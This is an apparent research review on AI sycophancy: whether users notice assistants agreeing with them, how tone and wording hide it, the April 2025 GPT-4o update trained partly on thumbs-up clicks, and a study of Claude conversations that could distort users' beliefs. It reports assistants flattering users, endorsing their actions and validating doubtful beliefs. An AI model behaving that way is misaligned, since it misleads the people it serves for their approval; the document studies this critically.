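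Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested five levels of validation instead of two extremes. As intended, people perceived more sycophancy at each higher level, but their trust in the assistant and their opinion of its competence rose at first and fell only when the validation became heavy. So, up to a point, people can notice that an assistant is more sycophantic and still trust it more.

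Rehani and colleagues also had language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rate 838 conversations on the same eight statements. The gaps between the two kinds of chatbot were even larger, at 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations. People saw nearly as much excitement in the challenging chatbots (3.51) as in the sycophantic ones (3.93), but the models rated the challenging ones 2.3 to 3.0 and the sycophantic ones 4.5 to 4.9. The models seem to have sorted the chatbots into two types and scored every factor to match. Yu and Rau also found that models put the five levels in the right order but used the scale differently from people. Language models can therefore help researchers sort thousands of conversations, but their ratings are a poor substitute for asking people what they notice.

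### Users who rate their own assistant

All the readers in those studies were observers, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that the person being flattered sees the flattery less clearly. Two other experiments questioned the people being flattered directly.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Participants outside the control group discussed personal matters up to twelve times with an assistant instructed to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The researchers chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. At the end, participants rated how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and on average their ratings matched its instructions. The contrast between the sycophantic and neutral assistants was subtler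 than the one Rehani's readers faced, because the neutral assistant did not argue. But it was sharper than in everyday use, because a second model had removed any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies.

The users of the sycophantic assistant did not think less of it for validating them. They found the conversations more helpful than the other users did and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks.

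In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans talked to GPT-4o about self-driving cars for about six minutes. The assistant began with an even-handed overview and asked for the user's opinion. An "adaptive" version then gave arguments only for the user's side, while a "consistent" version kept presenting both sides. Within each version, half the assistants complimented users with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!" and the other half were neutral and professional.

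Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "The LLM agent appeared to adjust its opinions to match mine", which is close to the definition of sycophantic agreement. The balanced overview had also given them something to compare the later replies with. Yet the adaptive version scored 4.58 out of 7 and the consistent version 4.01, a difference that is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but covers less than a tenth of the scale. Rehani's readers, who only had to say whether a chatbot agreed, rated the two kinds 44% of their scale apart. People seem to notice agreement easily but find it much harder to notice that it depends on their own opinion.

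Sun and Wang also measured how authentic the assistant seemed, by asking whether it came across as artificial, insincere or "pretending something just to please its users". Among the complimentary assistants, the adaptive version seemed less authentic than the consistent one (3.55 against 4.03 out of 7). Among the neutral assistants, it seemed more authentic (4.09 against 3.71). Sun and Wang call the first difference significant, but their standard errors suggest that neither difference is significant on its own, since they are only about 1.7 and 1.3 standard errors in size. The data do support the claim that the effect of adapting depended on the assistant's tone (p = 0.033). This is a little puzzling, because users rated the complimentary assistants as barely more complimentary than the neutral ones (4.97 against 4.81).

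Adapting affected trust less directly, in two ways. Users who found the assistant authentic also trusted it more, and Sun and Wang calculated that adapting, through its effect on perceived authenticity, lowered trust when the assistant was complimentary and raised it when the assistant was neutral. Users of the adaptive versions also felt less irritated and found less fault, and the less irritated or fault-finding users were, the more reliable and expert they considered the assistant. This fits Edwards and Smith's finding that people search harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with.

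In open-ended comments about the assistant, 26 users of the complimentary, adaptive version expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a human "yes man". If the four groups were equal in size, this group had 56 people and nearly half were sceptical, a much larger share than the seven of 24 students who described sycophancy in *Invisible Saboteurs*. But the questionnaire included statements about whether the assistant had changed its opinions to please the user, and some of the comments read like replies to them. If people saw those statements before writing their comments, they may have got the idea from them.

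Six participants noticed the agreement but thought they had earned it. A 26-year-old man considered whether the chatbot agreed because of its programming and decided that it didn't: "I think I was making good points about the future of driverless cars". He had used the neutral version, which was instructed to support whichever side he took. He had rejected the correct explanation, as naive realism would predict.

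### Methods that users describe

Some users go further and test their assistant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. The researchers read them for accounts of how people had recognised sycophancy.

Many users rely on wording to judge whether an assistant is simply agreeing with them. They distrust replies that open with "Perfect" or "Excellent", or that close with an offer beginning "Would you like me to". This helps them notice flattery, but not agreement expressed in plain language.

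Others test the assistant with material they can already judge, such as a piece of their own writing or a business idea they know is bad. This works only on questions users could have answered themselves, so they must assume that the assistant behaves the same way on questions they can't answer.

One user posed as a different person, apparently an irrational and hostile one, and found that ChatGPT also accepted that person's account without criticism. This is the closest of all the methods to a paired test because it changes who is asking.

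Users also compare ChatGPT with books, search engines, older versions of itself or rival assistants, and some report that Claude or Gemini criticised work that ChatGPT had praised. This contrast shows that at least one assistant is wrong, but not which one. Someone who pastes the same leading question into a second assistant may get the same slant again, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that they are right. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages, each stating which way the user was leaning, to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, on average.

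The posts show that some people detect sycophancy on their own and that their methods can be good, but not how many people do so, because a user who never suspects anything has no reason to post about it. The sample contains 54,014 people, about 0.5% of the forum's members, and many of them may not have been discussing sycophancy, because the 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "upset". Forum members had also had plenty of opportunity to hear about the problem after the public reaction to an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o that spring. The researchers didn't have the conversations themselves, so they couldn't check whether users were right, and some of the praise that users dismissed as sycophancy may have been deserved.

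One post describes a user whom ChatGPT had convinced that a project would succeed. The user stayed confident until after many other people had realised that the model was a people-pleaser, then lost all motivation and gave up the project. Levine's truth-default theory predicts this sequence.

### Whether noticing changes what people do

Some people rely less on an assistant when they notice that it is simply agreeing with them. In 2024, an early experiment had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version that agreed with them to an exaggerated degree. Everyone had to consult the assistant on the first question but could ignore it on the others. 47 of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

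But not all of those 29 had been fooled. Sixteen had never learned the correct answers, and 15 of these 16 said afterwards that the assistant was unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve explained that it tended to agree with what they already believed. They had noticed the sycophancy and followed the assistant's answers anyway, perhaps because the rules barred them from looking anything up.

People may also notice sycophancy and want it. In another experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people each talked briefly about a personal problem with three assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, labelled only A, B and C. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, while people who chose the challenging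 assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So most people seem to have chosen the sycophantic assistant for reasons other than a belief that it was impartial. The posts on r/ChatGPT are similarly divided. By the researchers' rough count of emotional words, about 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and about 10% was positive.

In other cases it is unclear whether people failed to notice or didn't mind. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports two studies, with 200 and 198 people, on policy discussions and on feedback about emails. One version of the assistant had instructions to put agreement above accuracy. In separate tests, in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version was right 8.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary assistant. Participants rated the two about equally for trust, respect and satisfaction.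 With roughly 50 people per version, each study could have missed a moderate difference. The tasks also gave participants little chance to catch an error, because a question such as whether a four-day working week should become standard has no correct answer to look up.

To show that noticing makes a difference, a change in decisions would be better evidence than ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the main evidence that users can take advice from a sycophantic assistant without being misled. The assistant moved people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations on one side and 0.10 on the other, which closed about a fifth of the gap between them. The estimated effect was in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks. On questions with a correct answer, people who had chatted with the assistant were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

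Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants whether they had noticed any sycophancy, so the idea that users allow for it is an inference, and one comparison in the experiment casts some doubt on it. Every participant used both the ordinary assistant and a more sycophantic one, without knowing which was which. Most of the convergence in their decisions disappeared with the more sycophantic assistant, yet they rated it only 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a scale from 1 to 5. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a difference that could be due to chance.

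If people had noticed the extra slant, they could have discounted it, and their decisions should have changed less. They may allow for a certain amount of sycophancy out of habit, without noticing when a particular assistant exceeds it. But the more sycophantic assistant also gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers, so even someone who fully recognized the slant would have had less to learn from it.

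It also matters which part of sycophancy people notice. Of the researchers' three measures, the share of supportive considerations best predicted how far the two sides converged, and the amount of flattery was the weakest predictor. These are only correlations, but Rathje and colleagues found something similar when they separated one-sided facts from validation. So learning to skip the compliments, as one Reddit user reported doing, would help little.

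The result may not carry over to every kind of advice. The tasks included investing money and estimating tax bills, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's identity is at stake, as in politics or personal conflict. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were surer that they were in the right after approval from an assistant than after disapproval, but no group decided without an assistant. Both results could hold if an ordinary assistant helps people choose an investment but makes them surer that they are right in a quarrel.

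### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in whether they tested the targets of sycophancy or observers, whether researchers asked them about it, whether it was in the tone or the substance of the replies, and whether people could compare the assistant with another. The table shows these differences alongside the main results.

| Experiment | Who judged | Direct question? | What varied | Comparison available? | Result |
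|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehani and colleagues | Observers | Yes | Tone and substance | No | Very large difference |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, three-week experiment | Targets | Yes | Mostly validation | No | Ratings matched the instructions |
| Sun and Wang | Targets | Yes | Substance and tone, separately | Only the balanced opening | Small difference |
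| Rathje and colleagues | Targets | About bias only | Tone and substance | No | Users thought the agreeing chatbot unbiased |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Targets | Only whether the chatbots differed | Mostly substance | Yes | 7 of 24 described sycophancy |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Targets | No | Mostly substance | Yes | Ratings hardly changed |

People seem much more likely to notice that an assistant is validating them when someone asks about it. Participants in the three-week experiment recognised validation in their own assistant when asked. Rathje and colleagues found that users thought an agreeing chatbot was unbiased, but the two findings are compatible because a user may notice the validation and think it fair.

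Tone makes people suspicious without being prompted. Reddit users often mention flattery as a sign, and the complimentary version in Sun and Wang's experiment drew the "yes man" comments. If one-sided arguments in a neutral tone had any effect, they made people less suspicious.

The difference between targets and observers is harder to measure. Vonk's research on flattery gives good reason to expect one, but every observer in the table also answered direct questions about an obvious contrast. Nobody has yet asked a user and a stranger the same questions about the user's conversation. We therefore can't use the gap between Rehani's readers and Sun and Wang's users to measure how much people miss because they are the ones being agreed with.

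Using a second assistant doesn't guarantee that people will notice sycophancy. Most of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* used two very different chatbots and still didn't identify the sycophancy, partly because they had asked each one about a different program. The Reddit users who succeeded were already suspicious, so they kept the question fixed and changed the assistant or the person asking.

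The man who asked about Christmas had none of these advantages. He was the target of the sycophancy, nobody asked him whether the reply was sycophantic, and he had no second reply to compare it with. Only the tone could have made him suspicious, and the same verdict in a drier tone would have given him no reason for suspicion.

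## Fluency, confidence and register as cues to objectivity

The man who asked about Christmas had no correct answer about his quarrel to compare with GPT-4o's reply, so he could judge the reply only by its form. Users in his position rely on surface cues, which are features of an answer's form that can vary without changing its accuracy. These include how easy the answer is to read, how confident it sounds, how long it is, and its register (the kind of language it uses, such as academic or chatty). A surface cue can help them notice sycophancy only if it is more or less common in sycophantic answers than in honest ones.

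### Ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "processing fluency". *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains how it can affect belief. A coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, so ease is sometimes a fair sign of a good argument. But a claim can also be easy to take in because the type is clear or because the reader has seen it before. People notice the ease more readily than its cause, so they take it as a sign of truth in either case.

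In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz asked 229 students to judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in colours that stood out well against a white screen, and others were in colours that were harder to read. The students judged the easily readable statements true more often, but the effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations and may not be reliable. In two online studies reported in *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Clear formatting alone probably does little to make an assistant's answer convincing.

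Repetition has a larger effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they found that people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a repeated statement would seem truer than a new one roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. People still show the effect when they know the relevant facts or are paid for accuracy, although it is less consistent for extremely implausible claims. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, with the largest increase at the second showing.

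An assistant that agrees with a user repeats the user's own claim. If it tells the man that he handled the announcement carefully, it repeats what he has probably told himself several times. A reply that finds him at fault has to raise things he hasn't thought of, such as what the news would mean to someone three weeks after a miscarriage. The agreeable reply might therefore feel truer even if both were equally well written. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments mostly used trivia and headlines rather than people's opinions of their own conduct.

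Fluency may be a reasonable guide to truth with human writers because, as Hassan and Barber note, the two often go together in everyday life. It is a poor guide with language models, which write smoothly whether they are right or wrong. The approving and disapproving replies about Christmas were both fluent, so fluency could not have helped anyone choose between them.

People can learn to stop trusting fluency. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Christian Unkelbach trained participants on a set of statements in which those that were easier to process tended to be false, the reverse of the usual relationship. Afterwards they judged fluent statements less true. Participants who learned this from differences in colour contrast, which made statements easier or harder to read, also applied it to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before. But they could learn it only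 because the experiment gave them feedback on which statements were true, and someone who asks an assistant about a family quarrel seldom gets such feedback.

### Confidence and length

In 2004 Paul Price and Eric Stone described a "confidence heuristic", the assumption that someone who sounds more certain knows more. Their participants compared two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate estimates that matched the results well, but participants tended to prefer the other, whose estimates were more extreme and overconfident.

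Two hypothetical advisers both say that the same ten stocks will probably rise, and seven of them do. The first gave each stock a 70% chance, which was exactly right, and the second gave each a 95% chance. The second adviser showed no more knowledge, since he picked the same stocks, but he sounds more expert.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues found a similar problem with language models in 2025. People who read a model's answers with its usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

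Longer answers can be slightly more accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested several models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Each additional 100 characters in an answer was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. At that rate, adding 1,000 characters would correspond to a drop of only about three percentage points, and the models' usual answers averaged just 877 characters. A reader who is noticeably more impressed by a longer answer is therefore overreacting to its length.

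An AI can reduce people's overconfidence in its answers by admitting uncertainty. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and showed some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

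But even an honest statement of confidence would not reveal sycophancy, because it indicates how likely the answer is to be right, not whether the assistant would have given someone else a different one. An assistant could say "I can't be certain, but I think you were being reasonable" to both people in a quarrel. The hedge might even make the verdict look more carefully considered.

Users can also become more confident without being able to check whether they should be. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had talked to the ordinary assistant were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. This held for questions with a correct answer, where their accuracy also improved, and for matters of preference, which have no correct answer to check against.

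### How neutral wording takes a side

Stanford suggests that users may miss sycophancy because the models rarely told them they were "right" and tended to use seemingly neutral, academic language. Its example is a reply to a man who asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed.

The reply begins with phrases that signal balance. After "while", a reader expects some criticism of the man, but the reply calls his actions only "unconventional", which means that few people do such things, not that they are wrong. "Seem to" sounds like a researcher being careful about the evidence, but the caution applies to the man's motive and not to whether he should have lied.

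The endorsement is in the description of that motive. The reply describes "a genuine desire to understand", which makes a man who lied for two years seem sincere. Describing what he wanted to understand as "the true dynamics" of the relationship makes the lie sound like an investigation. The closing words, "beyond material or financial contribution", imply that his girlfriend might have been interested in his money and that he had some reason to test her.

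He asked whether he had done wrong, but the model explained why he might have done it. The reply doesn't mention lying, and it refers to his girlfriend only through the phrase "your relationship". Leaving out the other person seems typical. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were significantly less likely than disapproving ones to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective.

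In plainer words, the reply would be "You lied to your girlfriend for two years to find out whether she cared about your money." This keeps the motive but no longer sounds like approval. Much of the endorsement therefore came from the wording. The man could also imagine his girlfriend reading the original reply, which she would probably not find neutral.

How much academic wording affects what users notice is less clear. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that an encyclopedic tone, frequent references to "studies" and the habit of presenting answers as summaries of existing views lead people to mistake a model's advice for scientific consensus. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it experimentally. Other research suggests that a personal style can also raise trust. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review, reports studies finding that the pronoun "I" and emotive language make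 a model's answers seem more credible and less risky, although users are angrier when such a model fails them.

Stanford's explanation is also untested. To test it, researchers could give some users an endorsement in academic language and others a blunt "you were right", with the same reasons in both, and ask each group whether the assistant had taken their side. Cheng and colleagues compared machine-like replies with friendly ones, which is a different contrast because a machine-like reply can still contain an explicit verdict.

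### The belief that computers are neutral

An answer may seem objective partly because of what the reader already believes about computers. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies communication, describes a "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, suggests that flattery may have a particularly strong effect when it comes from a computer, because users subconsciously see computers as more objective than humans.

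*Irresponsible Counselors* cites two studies as evidence that people see AI as impartial. Vicente and colleagues found that people in medical scenarios regarded AI systems as "objective, secure and impartial" even when the systems reproduced biases from their training data. Li found that people consider an algorithm's decisions less likely to result from self-interest or bad intentions.

Recent experiments with language models are evidence against the idea that people automatically treat computers as more reliable. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, an AI label lowered trust in the adviser's integrity. In one by Gallegos and colleagues, it made no significant difference to how accurate people thought policy messages were.

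These results don't rule out the machine heuristic, because integrity and objectivity are different. A user might doubt that a computer can have integrity but still think it has no reason to take sides. Cheng and colleagues report the AI label's effect on trust, quality and willingness to use the adviser again, but not on how objective the adviser seemed.

People may also apply the heuristic selectively. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that people judge algorithms fairer and more trustworthy when the outcome favours them. A user could then consider an assistant an impartial machine when it agrees with her and a badly designed one when it doesn't.

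Users who assume an AI assistant is neutral are partly right. If a man describes an argument with his brother's wife, the assistant has no stake in who wins, whereas his mother might. But it can still side with whichever of them is using it, and believing that it has no stake gives users no reason to check for this.

### Raising trust and hiding sycophancy

Most of this evidence shows that a cue raises trust, not that it hides sycophancy. Suppose people rate an honest assistant 5 out of 7 for objectivity and a sycophantic one 4 when both write plainly. If academic wording raises the scores to 6 and 5, people trust both assistants more but can tell them apart as well as before. If it raises both scores to 6, it has hidden the sycophancy. To tell which happens, researchers have to vary the wording and the assistant's agreement with users separately, then measure what users notice.

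Few studies have done this. Cheng and colleagues varied tone and approval independently, but mainly measured trust and the effect on users rather than detection. Sun and Wang come closest. They found that agreement made their assistant seem less authentic when it paid compliments and more authentic when it didn't. But they acknowledge that their neutral assistant was also more formal, so either the formal language or the lack of praise could have made its agreement more believable.

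In other studies, tone and agreement change together. Yu and Rau wrote replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", and about a thousand people rated them. Perceived sycophancy rose most sharply between the third level, which is polite and mildly supportive, and the fourth, which praises the user strongly. But the fourth level is also the first to side with the user outright, so either change could explain the jump. The scale includes an impersonal reply that takes no side and an effusive one that sides with the user, but it has no clear place for an impersonal reply that sides with the user, like the one to the man who pretended to be unemployed.

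Yu and Rau asked whether the assistant would have sided with the user "even if my actions were clearly in the wrong", which is very close to the definition of sycophantic agreement. They also asked whether the praise felt exaggerated. The answers to their six questions were so closely related that a single factor accounted for 72% of the variation. People can't see what an assistant would have said in other circumstances, so they may be inferring it from the praise they can see. Or the answers may be related only because the replies combined praise with agreement. Testing a reply that fully endorsed the user in dry language would separate these explanations.

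Tone may be difficult to separate completely from agreement, because people seem to hear disagreement as a kind of tone. The objective assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had instructions to be respectful and avoid unnecessary harshness, yet participants still found it less respectful than the others. Agreement, in turn, seems to make an assistant sound more supportive. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Both assistants had the same instructions on tone, but participants rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for validating them and recognising their strengths. They rated it no better for practical advice and new perspectives. Some of this difference may be due to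 wording, since the researchers had removed affirming phrases from the neutral assistant's replies.

### When a gushing tone is a warning

A gushing tone can make sycophancy easier to notice. The Reddit users who distrusted replies beginning with "Perfect" relied on this cue, and readers in the studies by Rehani and colleagues trusted fawning chatbots less. In the third of those studies, readers who saw more fawning also found the chatbot harder to interact with (a correlation of −0.20). Excessive praise may make an answer read less smoothly and therefore seem less convincing.

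The warning is partly valid. Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on ordinary questions, 11 points higher when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. The researchers trained two of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations, and these models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. The extra errors therefore seem to come from warmth and not from additional training in general.

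A warm tone is still weak evidence about any particular answer. Suppose a cold assistant gives in to a user's false belief 20% of the time and a warm one 31% of the time. A user who rejected every warm answer and accepted every cold one would wrongly reject 69% of the warm answers. If the two assistants answered equally many questions, she would also miss 39% of the errors, because the cold assistant made them. The comparison is also between models with different training, so it doesn't show that a single assistant is less reliable when it happens to be friendly.

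Whether removing the gushing tone also reduces agreement depends on the method. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent praise and sycophantic agreement separately, so a developer could probably reduce the compliments and leave the agreement almost unchanged. Users would then have less warning that the model is simply agreeing with them. Training a model to be colder might reduce both, but the results for the two cold models varied too much to count on it.

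Removing compliments is useful in itself, since flattery can influence even people who see through it. It also seems unlikely to make honest criticism harder to accept. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for signs that flattery and validation made unwelcome information easier to accept and found none. But users may take the absence of compliments as a sign that the assistant is impartial.

Familiar cues can mislead people in this way when they try to spot AI-written text. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written a dating profile, a job applicant's self-description or a host's profile on a rental site. The participants did little better than guessing. They took contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although these were unreliable. The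 researchers could use such cues to produce AI-written profiles that people judged to be human more often than profiles written by humans.

A user who judges sycophancy by its compliments could raise false alarms and also miss real cases. She would suspect a warm assistant that praised her for asking but told her she was wrong about her sister. She would find nothing suspicious in the reply to the man who pretended to be unemployed, because it contains no "great question", no exclamation mark and no statement that he was right.

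## What user ratings of deployed assistants show

The experiments described so far each involved at most a few thousand people, who were usually paid. Companies that run AI assistants have records of millions of conversations about real decisions, and some of those users rated the replies. The ratings show what users approve of, but not why. If the man who asked about Christmas had clicked thumbs-up on GPT-4o's reply, he might have thought it fair, found it comforting, or noticed that it took his side and not minded. The company would also have only his account of the quarrel, so it couldn't tell whether GPT-4o was wrong to agree with him.

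### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

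OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including whether replies are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's memory of its users and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks are therefore one suspected cause among several, and neither account reports testing their effect alone.

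Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of prompts. The results were generally good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model thought that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

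The A/B tests were a weak check on the new training signal because OpenAI judged them partly by the same kind of clicks, so a model that had learned from clicks to flatter users would also do well in the tests. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, but flattery could raise those too.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. By Wednesday, several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had contacted the software developer Simon Willison, who called it "a big story" (Willison, 2025).

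OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would take testers' impressions more seriously, let volunteers try some updates early, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Why users both approved and complained

Neither account includes figures for the A/B tests, so it is unclear how much users liked the update. High average ratings and a public outcry can easily occur together. Suppose that 1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users recognised the sycophancy, and that one in a thousand of those posted about it. That would produce 5,000 posts, enough for a news story, while the other 99% could still raise the average rating. In a test with 10,000 users, the same proportions would give 100 people who recognised the sycophancy and probably no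 posts.

After the release, people could also compare the new replies with those from the week before, or look at screenshots that other users had posted. Someone reading a stranger's screenshot is an observer and gets no pleasure from the compliment. Once the first complaints had spread, other users knew what to look for, as study participants do when a researcher asks them directly about sycophancy. The speed of the reaction therefore doesn't show how many people would have noticed on their own.

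Alternatively, people may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it. This would fit OpenAI's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. But in the three-week experiment described earlier, users of a sycophantic assistant felt more understood over time, so people don't always tire of validation, though they may tire faster of lavish praise.

Users complained about both tone and substance. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and wrote that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reports that users noticed the model agreeing with them even on topics that called for some pushback.

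Tone probably did more to set off the reaction. When Cheng and colleagues tested ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 on personal conflicts, both endorsed users' actions nearly as often as an assistant instructed to do so, yet this less effusive agreement seems to have caused far less protest. People are also much more likely to share screenshots of extreme replies, such as one that calls someone divine, than of a reply telling a man that he handled a family announcement carefully.

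OpenAI says some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testers had been told to focus on tone and style. If so, their comments are weak evidence that even specialists notice tone and style first when unprompted.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

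Anthropic's records allow a closer look at individual ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that could "disempower" users, that is, leave them with false beliefs or value judgements that are not really their own, or lead them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this happened, so they mainly assessed each conversation's potential to cause it.

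The researchers took 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of harm. One kind is false beliefs, which the researchers call "reality distortion". Leaving a minor factual error uncorrected counts as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion or making up information as severe. Reality distortion overlaps with sycophancy but is not the same, because the rating depends on how doubtful the belief is, not on what the assistant would have told someone else.

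Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it for every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for reality distortion, and about one in 200 had moderate or severe potential. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could distort a user's beliefs, and the most common subject was what other people thought or felt. Users often asked Claude for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely disputed it.

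The researchers applied the same method to more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This was true across all subjects, so the difference doesn't simply reflect people rating personal advice more generously than help with code.

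Sharma and colleagues argue that if users had noticed this potential and disliked it, the ratings would have shown it. That seems right, but users may have noticed it and liked it. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid reply. People who ask an assistant to confirm their beliefs may also be more likely to click thumbs-up when it does.

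The people who leave ratings are not typical users either, and the mix can change. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but that could happen even if Claude treated people the same way. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 40 have such potential and 600 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts those complaints to 200, the same 40 will make up 6.7% of the total instead of 4%.

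Users seemed to prefer disempowering answers, but selecting answers with a reward model trained on people's preferences did not make disempowering ones much more or less common. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one that the reward model scored highest. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

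### How ratings changed after users acted

Some users returned to a conversation to say what they had done. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs because of Claude in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), and signs that users had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). Typically, users who acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and then regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

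Among the rated conversations, those with signs that users had acted against their values received a much smaller share of thumbs-up than average. The same was true of conversations with signs that users had made value judgements that weren't their own, but there may have been few of these, since the researchers found none among the 1.5 million conversations. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs, however, still rated their conversations above average.

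Anthropic summarises this as users rating conversations favourably in the moment but poorly once they appear to have acted on them. The evidence for the poor ratings is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret. A user who sent Claude's message and was pleased with the result would not have counted, so low ratings were to be expected. For false beliefs, the selection favoured high ratings, because the signs included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that will usually click thumbs-up.

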